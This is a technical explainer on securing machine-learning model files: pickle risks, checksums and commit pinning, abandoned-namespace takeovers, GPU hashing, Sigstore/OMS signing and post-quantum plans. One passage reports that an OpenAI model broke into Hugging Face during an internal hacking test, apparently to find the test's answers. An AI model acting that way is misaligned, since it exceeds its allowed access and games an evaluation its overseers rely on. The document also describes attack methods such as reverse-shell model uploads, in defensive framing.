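The maintainers of safetensors have moved the project to the PyTorch Foundation and want a safe format "everywhere by default", according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*. They are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may save models in this format, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. Hugging Face's hub library already discourages saving models as pickle and will eventually remove the option.

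Kellas and colleagues expect pickle to remain in use alongside the safer formats because it can store almost any Python object, including unusual models and data structures. Ohayon and colleagues add that it is built into Python and existing libraries, and that people find it convenient to share a whole model in one file. Qin and colleagues prefer scanners to restricted loaders because scanners don't change how models are normally loaded, so harmless models with unusual objects still work.

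Libraries seem to need custom objects less than this suggests. In the PickleBall test, every model from 12 of the 16 libraries loaded under PyTorch's default restrictions, so those files contained little beyond tensors and simple values. Many of the custom objects in models from the other four come from the library's own code, which users have to install anyway. The developers of flair or YOLO could probably save only a table of weights and let the library rebuild the rest, though that would take work and would not help with models already published.

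On the same test files, the scanner ModelScan flagged 16 harmless models, compared with the 51 that PickleBall refused, but it missed nine malicious ones. A refusal wastes the user's time, whereas a missed attack can give an attacker control of the machine. But users who keep getting refusals may turn the restriction off, as flair's developers did. It makes sense to try the restricted loader first and reserve scanning and human review for the files it rejects.

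Pickle's share of new models may already be falling. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues later found them in 9.3%, counting only repositories less than a year old. The figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that new popular models use pickle much less often than older ones.

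Ohayon and colleagues report that more than 1.3 million pickle files were uploaded to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Some of those pickle files contain no weights. The transformers library automatically writes a small pickle file of training settings, and people who adapt a model often publish it with the adapted model. The model runs without that file, so publishers could leave it out.

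## Checksums and pinned versions

A restricted loader limits what a model file can do, but it doesn't check whether the file is the same one somebody examined last month. Users can check this with a checksum if they have a trustworthy value to compare it with.

Files can be corrupted without an attacker. Meta added a command for checking downloads to llama-stack, its toolkit for building on Llama models, because "subtle corruptions can easily happen with large file system writes". Corruption changes the file but not the published checksum, so users can detect it by computing the file's checksum and comparing the two. The same check detects changes made by a mirror, provided the user took the published checksum from the hub, not the mirror.

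Anyone who controls the hub or the publisher's account can replace the checksum along with the file, so the user needs a checksum from another source. The publisher's own website may have one, or the user can keep a record. Suppose a bank examines the example model in March and stores the SHA-256 values of all eight files on its own systems. In June it downloads the model again and compares the new files' values with the stored ones. Someone who broke into the hub in May could not have changed the bank's record. A match shows only that the files are the same as in March, so any problem the March examination missed would still be there.

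### How Hugging Face identifies a version

Each model on Hugging Face is a repository in Git, a version-control system. Git records every saved change as a commit, a snapshot of all the files, and gives it a 40-character identifier. It calculates the identifier from a description of the snapshot that includes a hash of the file list, which in turn includes a hash of each file. If the publisher corrects one letter in the chat template, the new commit therefore gets a different identifier.

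Git handles huge files poorly, so in place of a 4-gigabyte weight file, the repository holds a few lines of text with the file's size and SHA-256 checksum, and the hub stores the file itself elsewhere. The commit identifier depends on that checksum, so it still covers the weights. Other programs can also use the checksums. Docs.rs' *hf_fetch_model/cache.rs* documents an independent download program that checks the files on a user's disk against them.

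Hugging Face's client stores one copy of each downloaded file under a name derived from the file's contents. Each version of a model consists of links to those files, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. If somebody later edits a stored file, its name stays the same, and it will load as usual unless a program recalculates its checksum.

The client's `hf cache verify` command fetches the hub's list of files for a version, matches them with the local copies, and calculates and compares the checksums (Hugging Face, 2025). Because this is a separate command, an ordinary download probably does not end with the same full comparison, so users who want one have to run the command themselves.

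The command fails if a checksum differs, but it only prints a warning if a file is missing or extra, unless the user chooses a stricter setting described in Hugging Face's documentation. The stricter setting is better for models because someone with access to the folder could add a chat template or a Python file without touching any file on the hub's list. By default, an automated process that only checks whether the command failed would miss the added file.

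### Branch names and fixed commits

A program can request a model by branch, tag or commit identifier. A branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work, and the usual one is called "main". The manual for *Package {hfhub}*, a download client for R, lists "main" as the default. The introductory examples in Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.25.1* give only the model's name, so people who copy them will also get whichever commit is newest.

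According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the client reuses a cached file, but downloads a new one if the publisher has updated it and the program requests the latest version. A server may therefore run different files after a restart, even if the company hasn't changed its own code. Tags are somewhat more stable, but the publisher can delete a tag and reuse its name for another commit.

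A download that requests files by branch name can mix two versions if the branch changes between requests. The Diffusers flaw in which an attacker changed the configuration between two requests depended on this. If both requests had used the same commit identifier, they would have referred to the same version of the files.

Pinning a commit protects well against a thief who has the publisher's access token. The thief can add commits and move "main", but the old identifier still refers to the old files. Pinning protects less well against the hub itself, because a program that does not check the files it receives is trusting the hub to return the right ones. To remove that trust, the program would have to recalculate the hashes that connect the files to the identifier, or compare the files with SHA-256 values in the user's own record. The second method is simpler and avoids relying on SHA-1,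 the older hash function that Git normally uses for identifiers. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 checksum.

Users should also be careful where they get the identifier. Hugging Face lets people propose changes to other people's models, and the proposed files are available from the same repository under names such as "refs/pr/5". An identifier copied from a forum post might belong to a proposal that the publisher never accepted.

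A pin covers one repository, so a pinned Python file can still fetch something else from an unpinned address. The unsafe downloads that Siddiq and colleagues found in custom model code are therefore a problem even when the repository is pinned.

### Abandoned account names

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name, as in "company/model". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone can register a publisher's account name after the publisher deletes its account. The new owner can then recreate the model under its old name, and programs that request the model by name will download the replacement.

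After a simple deletion, users might notice a problem because their downloads fail until somebody takes over the name. They get no such warning if the publisher first transferred the model to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so downloads continue to work. But if the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect.

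Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts, and Google still marked some of these as verified for deployment on Vertex AI. For each service, the researchers registered one abandoned name, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and deployed it, which gave them access to the machine running the model. On Vertex AI this was an isolated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud, and they removed the hostile code afterwards.

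Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now protects Vertex AI's customers by searching its catalogue daily for models without a publisher and blocking their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that contain names anyone could register, and they consider the underlying problem unsolved.

Pinning to a commit solves most of this problem. The attacker's new repository does not contain the old commit, so a request for it fails. If the attacker copied the original repository with its full history, the request would succeed but return the original files. Pinning does not keep a model available after its publisher deletes the repository, so a company that depends on a model should keep its own copy.

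| What the program uses | Thief takes over the publisher's account | Stranger registers the abandoned name | Attacker controls the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name or branch | Attacker's files | Attacker's files | Attacker's files |
| Commit identifier | Original files, or an error if the thief deletes them | Error, or the original files | Possibly altered files |
| Commit identifier and the user's own checksums | Original files, or an error | Error, or the original files | Altered files fail the comparison |

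### What the July 2026 intrusion showed about model files

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made the last column of the table less hypothetical. OpenAI later said one of its models caused the breach (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The model was taking an internal test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes the model broke in to look for the answers.

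On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and that its container images and published software packages were clean. On 27 July it published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In the summary reproduced by Schneier on Security, the company dates the agent's recovered actions to between 9 and 13 July and says more firmly that no customer-facing models were affected.

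These are the company's own findings. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but users can't confirm them independently from the hub's current checksums. A user who recorded a model's SHA-256 values before 9 July could check that model without relying on Hugging Face.

### The time it takes to hash a model

To calculate a checksum, a program has to read every byte, so the time is roughly the file size divided by the hashing speed. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at 1 gigabyte per second takes 140 seconds. The 16-gigabyte example model would take 16 seconds. Meta made its check a separate command because it would add several minutes to the already long download of Llama's 405-billion-weight model.

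SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a second processor core can't start in the middle. The usual solution is to split the model into pieces, called shards, and calculate a checksum for each. With 140 shards of 1 gigabyte and 20 cores working at 1 gigabyte per second each, the hashing would take 7 seconds if the disk could supply 20 gigabytes per second. If the disk supplied only 7 gigabytes per second, the job would take 20 seconds, and adding cores wouldn't help.

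According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, its library for signing models calculates a SHA-256 checksum for each file by default and can work on several files at once, which already suits a model in four equal parts. An optional setting splits files into 1-gigabyte shards, which makes the manifest longer. BLAKE3, a newer hash function that the library also supports, doesn't need shards because it is parallel by design. The publisher and the user must choose the same settings. Shard checksums also can't be compared with the hub's values, which cover whole files.

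Measurements by Meiklejohn and colleagues on one large server work out to about 20 gigabytes per second for the smaller Llama model but only about 1.2 for the larger one. The smaller model probably fitted into fast memory, while the server had to read the larger one from slower storage.

### Hashing on graphics processors

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of small calculations at once. Two designs from October 2025 move the hashing to the GPU. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue that users should check a model every time they load it, because insiders can alter stored models, and that the check must therefore be fast. Some systems also copy models straight from storage into GPU memory, so the main processor never handles the data and cannot hash it.

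Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them in parallel. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one value remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model and the largest in the tests, has about a million blocks and needs roughly 20 rounds of pairing.

Frameworks store a model's layers in separate parts of GPU memory. One version of Sentry first copies them into a single contiguous block, which doubles the memory needed. Another version checksums each layer separately, which helps if a later developer retrains only some of them. The version that reads the layers in place was usually the fastest, and it needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

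Gan and Ghodsi compared hashing on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card and a 64-core AMD processor. The fastest version of Sentry, running on the card, was 11 to 269 times as fast as the processor. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a hash function that runs slowly on ordinary processors. They report that hashing this model on the processor takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the function. If that time was for SHA3, Sentry reduced it to about a tenth of a second. The speedup with SHA-256 was smaller, at most about 30 times on this card, because modern processors have special instructions for it.

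The comparison somewhat favors the GPU because the baseline was ordinary software signing, which hashes the model sequentially. Splitting the work into shards and using all 64 cores would probably have narrowed the gap. The tests also did not include a model too large for one graphics card, the case where users would most like to save time.

Sentry assumes that the publisher's and user's machines run the signing and checking software correctly, and it currently works only on NVIDIA cards. Because it hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory, it can't stop hostile instructions in a pickle file, which run while the file is loading. Sentry therefore needs a data-only format or a restricted loader. The configuration, tokenizer and template also need an ordinary checksum, but they are so small that this takes almost no time.

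*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), from Intel's research laboratory, proposes a similar design. Spoczynski and Melara claim that it cuts verification time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but the performance section gives no measured times. Their claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte can apply only to data already on the GPU, because moving 100 gigabytes there from main memory takes about three seconds at the paper's figure of 32 gigabytes per second.

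Their design also aims to protect the model after the check. It relies on Intel's TDX, which isolates a virtual machine from its host computer, and on a planned addition that would extend that isolation to the GPU. The user has to trust Intel's hardware and the GPU but not the host's operating system. Spoczynski and Melara list proof from the hardware and tamper-proof checking as future capabilities, so for now the design offers only faster hashing.

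### Changes between the check and the load

Checking a file and loading it are usually separate steps. A program reads the file from disk and confirms that its checksum matches, then the loader opens the file again. Someone who can write to the disk can replace the file in between, so that the model that runs is not the one that was checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The interval may be a fraction of a second, or months if a company checks a model once and loads it from the same folder every day.

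The sample PyTorch loader that Spoczynski and Melara publish leaves a gap between checking a file and loading it, although closing that gap is one of their aims. The loader reads the whole file to calculate the hash, then passes the file's path to PyTorch, which reads the file again.

The simplest remedy is to read the file once, hash the bytes in memory and load the model from those same bytes. For the example model, this needs about 4 gigabytes of memory at a time, because the loader can handle the weight files one by one. A company can also copy the model into a folder that only an administrator can change, then check and load it there. Checking the model before copying it would leave the copy unchecked.

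Symbolic links create a similar problem, since someone can redirect a link after the check without touching the file that passed. Sigstore's library stops with an error if it finds symbolic links in a model folder, unless the user allows them. Hugging Face's cache normally uses these links, so users can download a model to an ordinary folder before checking it with the library.

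## How a model is signed and the signature checked

A stored checksum helps only people who have examined the model before. Someone who downloads it for the first time needs the publisher's list of checksums and some assurance that nobody replaced the list on the way. If the publisher signs the list, the hub and any mirrors can distribute it with the model.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a single signature file that covers everything in a model's folder, whatever format the weights are in. The main software for creating and checking the signature is the model-signing library from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software.

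### From eight files to one signature file

Suppose the company in the earlier example wants to sign its repository. The library calculates a SHA-256 checksum for each of the eight files, then writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its checksum. The company signs only this manifest, which takes up less than a kilobyte for the 16-gigabyte model, at roughly 100 bytes per entry.

Two programs could write the same eight entries in different orders or with different spacing, and the two versions would have different hashes. CoSAI therefore recommends converting the manifest to one agreed form before signing. A program can also combine the checksums into a single value that other documents can use to refer to the whole model.

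The library puts the manifest into a statement that follows in-toto, a framework for signed claims about software. A label marks the statement as a model signature, because in-toto can also carry other kinds of claim. CoSAI's examples include claims that a company made the model by a certain process from certain inputs, or that the model reached a certain score on a test. An OMS signature is mainly a simpler claim that the files at the listed paths had the listed checksums when the signer signed them. Its developers plan to add fields for information such as the training data.

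Next, the statement is signed with the signer's private key, and the library wraps the statement and signature in an envelope. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), this saves the publisher from distributing the manifest and its signature as two files. The last layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds the information a user needs to check the signature.

| Layer | What it adds for the example model |
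|---|---|
| File checksums | Eight SHA-256 values |
| Manifest | The path of each file, next to its checksum |
| in-toto statement | A label that marks the content as a model signature |
| Envelope | The signature over the statement |
| Sigstore bundle | A certificate or details of the public key and, for some signatures, proof of an entry in a public log |

Signing produces a small text file, named model.sig by default, which the company uploads alongside the eight model files. The signature file cannot contain its own checksum, so the manifest does not list it. Signing does not change the model files, so programs that do not support signing can load them as before.

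If the company corrects a typo in the configuration file, it has to issue a new signature, but the four weight files stay the same and nobody has to download them again. If the model were signed as one big package, the publisher would have to redistribute all of it after every small change, as Red Hat points out.

Some companies store models in container registries, which were built for packaged software. *Model Transparency*, from securesign, describes a variant of the library that can attach a signature to a model in such a registry and later check whether the files in a local folder match the signed copy.

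### Checking the signature

A user who has the eight files and the signature file needs to do four things:

1. Check that the signature is valid for the statement in the envelope.
2. Check that the signer is the person or organisation the user expected.
3. Calculate the checksums of the files on disk and build a new manifest from them.
4. Compare the new manifest with the signed one.

The first two steps take almost no time because they involve only the small signature file. Doing them first avoids reading 16 gigabytes if the signature is invalid or belongs to a stranger. The third step takes as long as any other hashing of the model. The library has to hash the files the same way the signer did, and since version 0.3.1 it has determined the right settings from the signature.

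The comparison covers file names as well as contents. If a mirror alters a weight file, that file's checksum no longer matches the one in the signed manifest. If someone deletes the chat template, the manifest has an entry with no matching file. If someone adds a Python file, the folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list. By default, the library rejects the model in all three cases.

Signing works with default settings. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), verification has no sensible defaults, so the user has to supply the method and the expected signer.

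### Where the private key is kept

OMS does not require any particular kind of key. The simplest option is a bare key pair, which a publisher can create with two short commands. The publisher keeps the private key in a file and gives the public key to users. Every user has to get the public key from a trustworthy source, and get the new one if the publisher replaces it.

A certificate makes it easier to replace a key. It is a signed document in which a certificate authority, an organisation that users already trust, states that a public key belongs to a named company. Users keep the authority's certificate and can accept any key the authority vouches for. A company can also issue a certificate to itself, but then nobody else vouches for it, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-issued certificates.

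A hardware device keeps the private key inside a chip and makes the signatures there, so the key never has to be stored in a file. The library can use devices that support PKCS #11, a standard interface for such devices. The publisher copies the public key from the device into a file for users.

All of these options require the publisher to protect a key for years. Keyless signing avoids this by using a private key for only one signature.

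### Keyless signing step by step

Two services do most of the work in keyless signing. Fulcio is Sigstore's certificate authority, and Rekor is its transparency log, a public record to which the operator can add entries but from which nobody should be able to remove them. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* describes much the same sequence for Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing containers and other files:

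1. The signing program creates a new key pair on the signer's machine.
2. The signer logs in to an existing account. People can use Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login provider returns a token, a short signed note that identifies the account.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that account. It is valid only for long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the statement with the private key.
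5. Rekor records the signature and certificate, and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
6. The program stores the certificate and the proof in the bundle. It has no further use for the private key.

An automated job can follow the same steps. If the company builds its releases on GitHub, for example, the certificate names the file that defines the release job and the branch the job ran from. A user can then require a signature from that job and reject one from an employee's personal account.

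A user may check the model long after the certificate has expired. The log entry is timestamped, so the user's program can confirm that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

The proof from Rekor uses a Merkle tree, the same structure of paired hashes that Sentry builds from blocks of weights. Suppose a log has eight entries. To prove that entry 5 is among them, Rekor supplies three hashes: the one for entry 6, the one for entries 7 and 8 together, and the one for entries 1 to 4 together. The user's program combines these with entry 5 and should arrive at the value at the top of the tree. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries would need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

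The log's operator signs the tree's top value at intervals, and each signed value is called a checkpoint. A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, showing users one with a forged entry and the publisher one without it. Independent witnesses can make this harder by adding their own signatures to the checkpoints they have seen.

Anyone can search the public log and see who signed and when. A company that wants to keep this private can run its own copies of Fulcio and Rekor, which the library supports. The company then loses some of the log's benefit, because outsiders can no longer check it for suspicious entries.

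### What a thief could do with each credential

In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, a proposal to Sigstore's developers, Hayden-IO considers what an attacker could do with each of Sigstore's keys. The proposal concerns keys recovered mathematically, but the consequences are much the same for a stolen key. The table adds the long-term keys that publishers hold themselves.

| What the thief has | What the thief can sign | What the log reveals |
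|---|---|---|
| A long-term private key | Any model in the publisher's name, until users stop accepting the key | Nothing, because the library logs only Sigstore signatures |
| Access to a hardware device | Any model, but only while the access lasts | Nothing |
| The private key from one keyless signature | Other models, until the certificate expires | An extra entry under the publisher's identity |
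| The publisher's login, or the login provider's own key | Any model, with a new certificate each time | An entry for every signature |
| Fulcio's key | Any model in anybody's name | An entry for every signature |
| Rekor's key as well as one of the above | The same, with a forged proof from the log | Possibly nothing |

In most of the keyless rows, the thief's forged signatures pass verification, at least for a while, and the log exposes them only if someone checks it. Sigstore advises publishers to watch the log for their own identity, and it has been developing a program that does this automatically.

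A rogue insider with the right login can still sign a model as the company, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* claims that logging prevents this. The company can then find the log entry, work out which model it covers and warn people, but the warning comes too late for anyone who has already loaded the model. The forged signature also remains mathematically valid, so users must be told to reject it.

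Keyless signing still seems the better choice for most publishers. A thief who copies a long-term key file can use it unnoticed for years. With a stolen login, each signature the thief makes leaves a public entry, and the thief loses access once the publisher secures the account. The hub-login scheme that Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest has the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Checking one of IBM's Granite models

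IBM signs models in Granite, its family of openly released language models, and publishes instructions on its website for checking the signatures. It still calls signing an experimental feature.

IBM tells users to download the full weight files first and to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed any file in the folder. A user who copies only the Git repository gets short text stand-ins for the weight files, and the checksums will not match.

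The user then installs the library and runs one command that specifies the signature file, the expected signer's address (Granite.Preview@ibm.com), the login provider that must have confirmed that address (IBM's own login service), and two paths to ignore. The command doesn't specify a private Sigstore installation, so the library uses the public one.

The library first checks the signature and the log entry, then checks that the certificate contains the expected address and identity provider. Both must match, because the provider decides who may log in under an address. If users accepted any provider, an attacker could look for one that lets people log in under IBM's address without checking that they control it. The library then hashes every file in the folder except the ignored ones and compares the hashes with the signed manifest.

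Ignoring these two paths is harmless here because neither affects how the model loads or behaves. One is the folder where Git keeps its history, which differs between copies. The other is a small settings file that specifies which files Git should store separately.

The text of IBM's page refers to version 1.0.1 of the library, but the command installs version 1.1.1. The signer's address is in lower case in the text but has capitals in the command. A case-sensitive check would treat these as different addresses, so copying the command is safer than retyping the address from the text.

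Someone who controlled the Hugging Face page could replace the model and its signature, and change the expected address in the description to their own. A user who takes the address from IBM's website avoids this attack.

In Red Hat's demonstration, a user downloads a small Granite model from IBM, signs it through their own login and checks it successfully. When the user deletes the configuration file and checks again, the library reports a mismatch. The demonstration also shows that anybody can sign IBM's model.

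### Mistakes that make a successful check worthless

A program that accepts any valid signature gives almost no protection, because an attacker can change the model, sign it with a free account and upload the changed model with a valid signature. The same mistake is possible with bare keys. If the program trusts a public key included in the bundle, it confirms only that whoever made the bundle had the matching private key. The user needs a key from another source to compare with the bundled one.

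Ignoring the wrong files is just as dangerous. According to Sigstore's change log, *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the library added an option to ignore any file that the manifest does not list. This helps people who keep notes or test results in the model's folder. But if the example company stored its chat template inside the tokenizer's settings, an attacker could add a separate template file that the loading program might prefer. An added Python file or a pickle copy of the weights would also pass the check.

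Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the signer left out, and the library can skip those files automatically during verification. If a publisher excluded the chat template, the signature would therefore stay valid even if someone changed the template. Users can check whether the signed list includes every file that their software will read.

In December 2025, ralphbean (2025) proposed that the library should by default exclude other signatures and signed claims about the model from what it signs. Otherwise, each new claim added to the folder would invalidate the original signature. The library would exclude these files by name, which is safe as long as no program that loads the model reads a file with one of those names.

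Checking each file separately is a less obvious mistake. If the company signs every file individually and has released two versions of its model, an attacker who controls a mirror could combine the new weights with the old configuration file, and all eight signatures would be valid. Red Hat gives this mixing as a reason not to sign files individually. The attacker could also delete a file without causing any signature check to fail, and could swap two files unless each signature covers the file's name. A manifest prevents all three attacks because it fixes the whole set of names and contents.

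CoSAI sees a use for checking only part of a manifest. A repository may contain the same weights in both safetensors and pickle, and a user who needs only the safetensors copy shouldn't have to hash the other. This is reasonable if the loading program then reads only the files that passed. A complete check is safer if the user gives a library the whole folder and lets it choose which files to load.

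Even with a complete check, users cannot tell whether they have the newest version. An attacker who controls the hub could put back an old release with a known flaw, and the company's signature on it would still be valid. Users who also pin the version would notice the change.

Finally, the checking program itself can be faulty. When verification failed, the command-line tool in version 1.0 of the library could still report that it had passed and signal success to other programs. An automated process that relied on the tool would have accepted altered models. Sigstore fixed the error in version 1.0.1. A company can catch this kind of fault, as well as mistakes in its own settings, by regularly giving its process an altered model and checking that the process rejects it.

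### The signature algorithm

Sigstore has relied on the ECDSA algorithm with the elliptic curve P-256. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The private key is a secret number d, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point G to itself d times. Calculating the public key from d is quick, but recovering d from the public key is extremely slow. The best general methods known until recently took about 2^128 operations for P-256.

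Trail of Bits explains that Sigstore deliberately built this one algorithm into most of its software because systems that allow several algorithms have a history of serious flaws. For example, JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login credentials, could specify the algorithm that protected them, and some programs accepted the value "none". An attacker could then forge any token without signing it.

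Fixing the algorithm also causes problems, because companies may use a signed file for 20 years and the algorithm may not stay secure that long. Some organisations must also follow rules that require other algorithms. Over about two years, Trail of Bits and the Sigstore community therefore added a list of approved suites to Sigstore, each of which specifies a signature algorithm and a hash function. The user's settings determine which suites are accepted, and the signed data cannot change this.

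The company tested this with a private copy of Rekor that accepted only two suites. The copy recorded a signature made with the larger P-521 curve and rejected one made with P-256. Cosign users have this choice, but model publishers don't automatically get it because the model-signing library uses a different Sigstore component for keyless signing. Publishers with a hardware device can already choose P-384 or P-521.

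### Plans for post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could derive private keys from public ones for ECDSA and for RSA, the other widely used kind of signature. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published two replacement signature algorithms that should resist such computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Sigstore chose ML-DSA because its signatures are smaller, according to its published plan (Sigstore, 2025). Under the plan, people could first experiment with their own signing programs, and the public Fulcio and Rekor services would not adopt the algorithm until Go, the programming language they use, had a well-tested version of it.

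Even ML-DSA signatures are large. Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, gives 3,309 bytes for a common version, compared with about 72 for ECDSA with P-256. Conner, who works at Red Hat, compared three ways to add such signatures:

| Design | What it protects | Size of one bundle | Size of one log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Sigstore | Nothing against quantum computers | 6.5 KB | 1.7 KB |
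| Two signatures on log records | The log | 16.9 KB | 6.4 KB |
| Two signatures on every certificate | Certificates | 43.6 KB | 19.3 KB |
| One pair of signatures for a batch of certificates | Certificates | 15.1 KB | 0.5 KB per certificate in a batch of 295 |

An extra 37 kilobytes in the bundle should matter little to the publisher of a 16-gigabyte model. The burden is mainly on the log's operator, who has to store an entry for every signature on every kind of software. The batch design saves most of that space, but all client programs would have to change, and signers would have to wait for a batch to fill. That wait would probably be acceptable to someone who signs a model once every few months.

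None of the three designs changes the signature on the manifest itself, which depends on the signer's own key, but protecting the log can still help users tell old signatures from later forgeries. Hayden-IO proposes adding an ML-DSA signature to each of Rekor's checkpoints. If the company signs a model in 2027 and somebody breaks ECDSA in 2032, users could reject ECDSA signatures logged after a certain point and continue to trust earlier ones. An attacker could forge the company's signature, but could not forge an ML-DSA checkpoint to show that it was in the log in 2027.

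More recently, in the talk *Simplicity through Transparency*, Sigstore maintainer Blauzvern presented a log-based design that reduces the data needed for verification to a signed checkpoint. Conner's slides still list the timeline for the move to this design as an open question.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had discovered mathematical flaws in cryptography now used online. According to the statement, the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

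The statement refers only to "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". It doesn't specify an algorithm or mention signatures, P-256 or Sigstore, so it doesn't yet support any conclusion about model signatures.

Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms the companies meant. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for the most sensitive US government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied the list of algorithms that the NSA wanted those systems to phase out. It included 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 but not RSA, so he inferred that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. But as another expert pointed out, the NSA had already dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, and nobody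 has confirmed an attack from that time.

Browser makers acted without waiting for confirmation. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, under the plan in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. This affects websites, not model signatures. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has not received the details either, according to its *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. Mozilla's engineers assume that well-funded states may now be able to break at least one widely used system. They group P-256 with the weaker algorithms and do not consider P-384 at immediate risk. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told reporters that the browser makers' moves did not indicate a practical break of P-256, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

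Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an attack on elliptic curves published by a team in Bochum, Germany. The attack needs no quantum computer and becomes faster than the older general methods as the curves get larger. The team did not estimate how much computation it would take to break P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way. It is not known whether the attack is related to the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found.

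If P-256 turns out to be weak, publishers with a long-term P-256 key would be at greater risk than those who sign keylessly. Their public key is widely distributed, and anyone who worked out the private key could sign models without leaving a trace in a log. To forge a keyless signature, an attacker would have to recover the signing key before its certificate expired, or else attack the keys of Fulcio, Rekor or a login provider.

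On 30 November, Anthropic released papers that include a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, Sigstore's intended replacement algorithm. According to the company's announcement, which thezvi reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the attack beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* reports that independent cryptographers agree the attack falls far short of breaking the standard and recommend continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms. They also advise combining algorithms that rest on different mathematics. Conner's designs do this by pairing ML-DSA with ECDSA, but the pair would offer less protection if ECDSA were already weak. The attack does not affect SLH-DSA, which Sigstore passed over because of its size.

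NIST announced on 3 December that it would retire the older algorithms sooner than planned, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Sigstore had apparently not responded publicly to any of these announcements by 5 December.

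## Who signs models and why most publishers do not

Signing a model takes a few commands and, for most models, a few seconds of computing, but few publishers are known to do it. The only large measurement of signing ends in December 2023, before the current tools existed, but it compared Hugging Face with older software registries that had tried different approaches.

### Signing rates in four registries

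*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) covers Hugging Face and three sites from which programmers download software. Maven Central holds Java packages, PyPI Python packages, and Docker Hub container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. To see how signing habits changed between 2015 and 2023, the researchers counted only projects with at least five versions, which left 128,338 of about 560,000 models on Hugging Face.

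| Registry | Position on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Played down from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The last column makes Maven and PyPI look somewhat worse than they should, because the study counted a signature as invalid if its key had since expired. It makes Docker Hub look better than it should, because Docker Hub's tool did not let anyone upload a faulty signature, so the researchers could check only whether a signature existed.

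On Hugging Face, publishers sign individual commits rather than whole models. The models in the study received 2.02 million commits in 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and the hub could verify 296 of those signatures. Even if every signed commit belonged to a different model, only about 1% of the 100,000 models updated that year would have had a signed commit. Publishers can also add unsigned commits after a signed one, so the latest version of a model may include unsigned changes.

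### What changed publishers' habits

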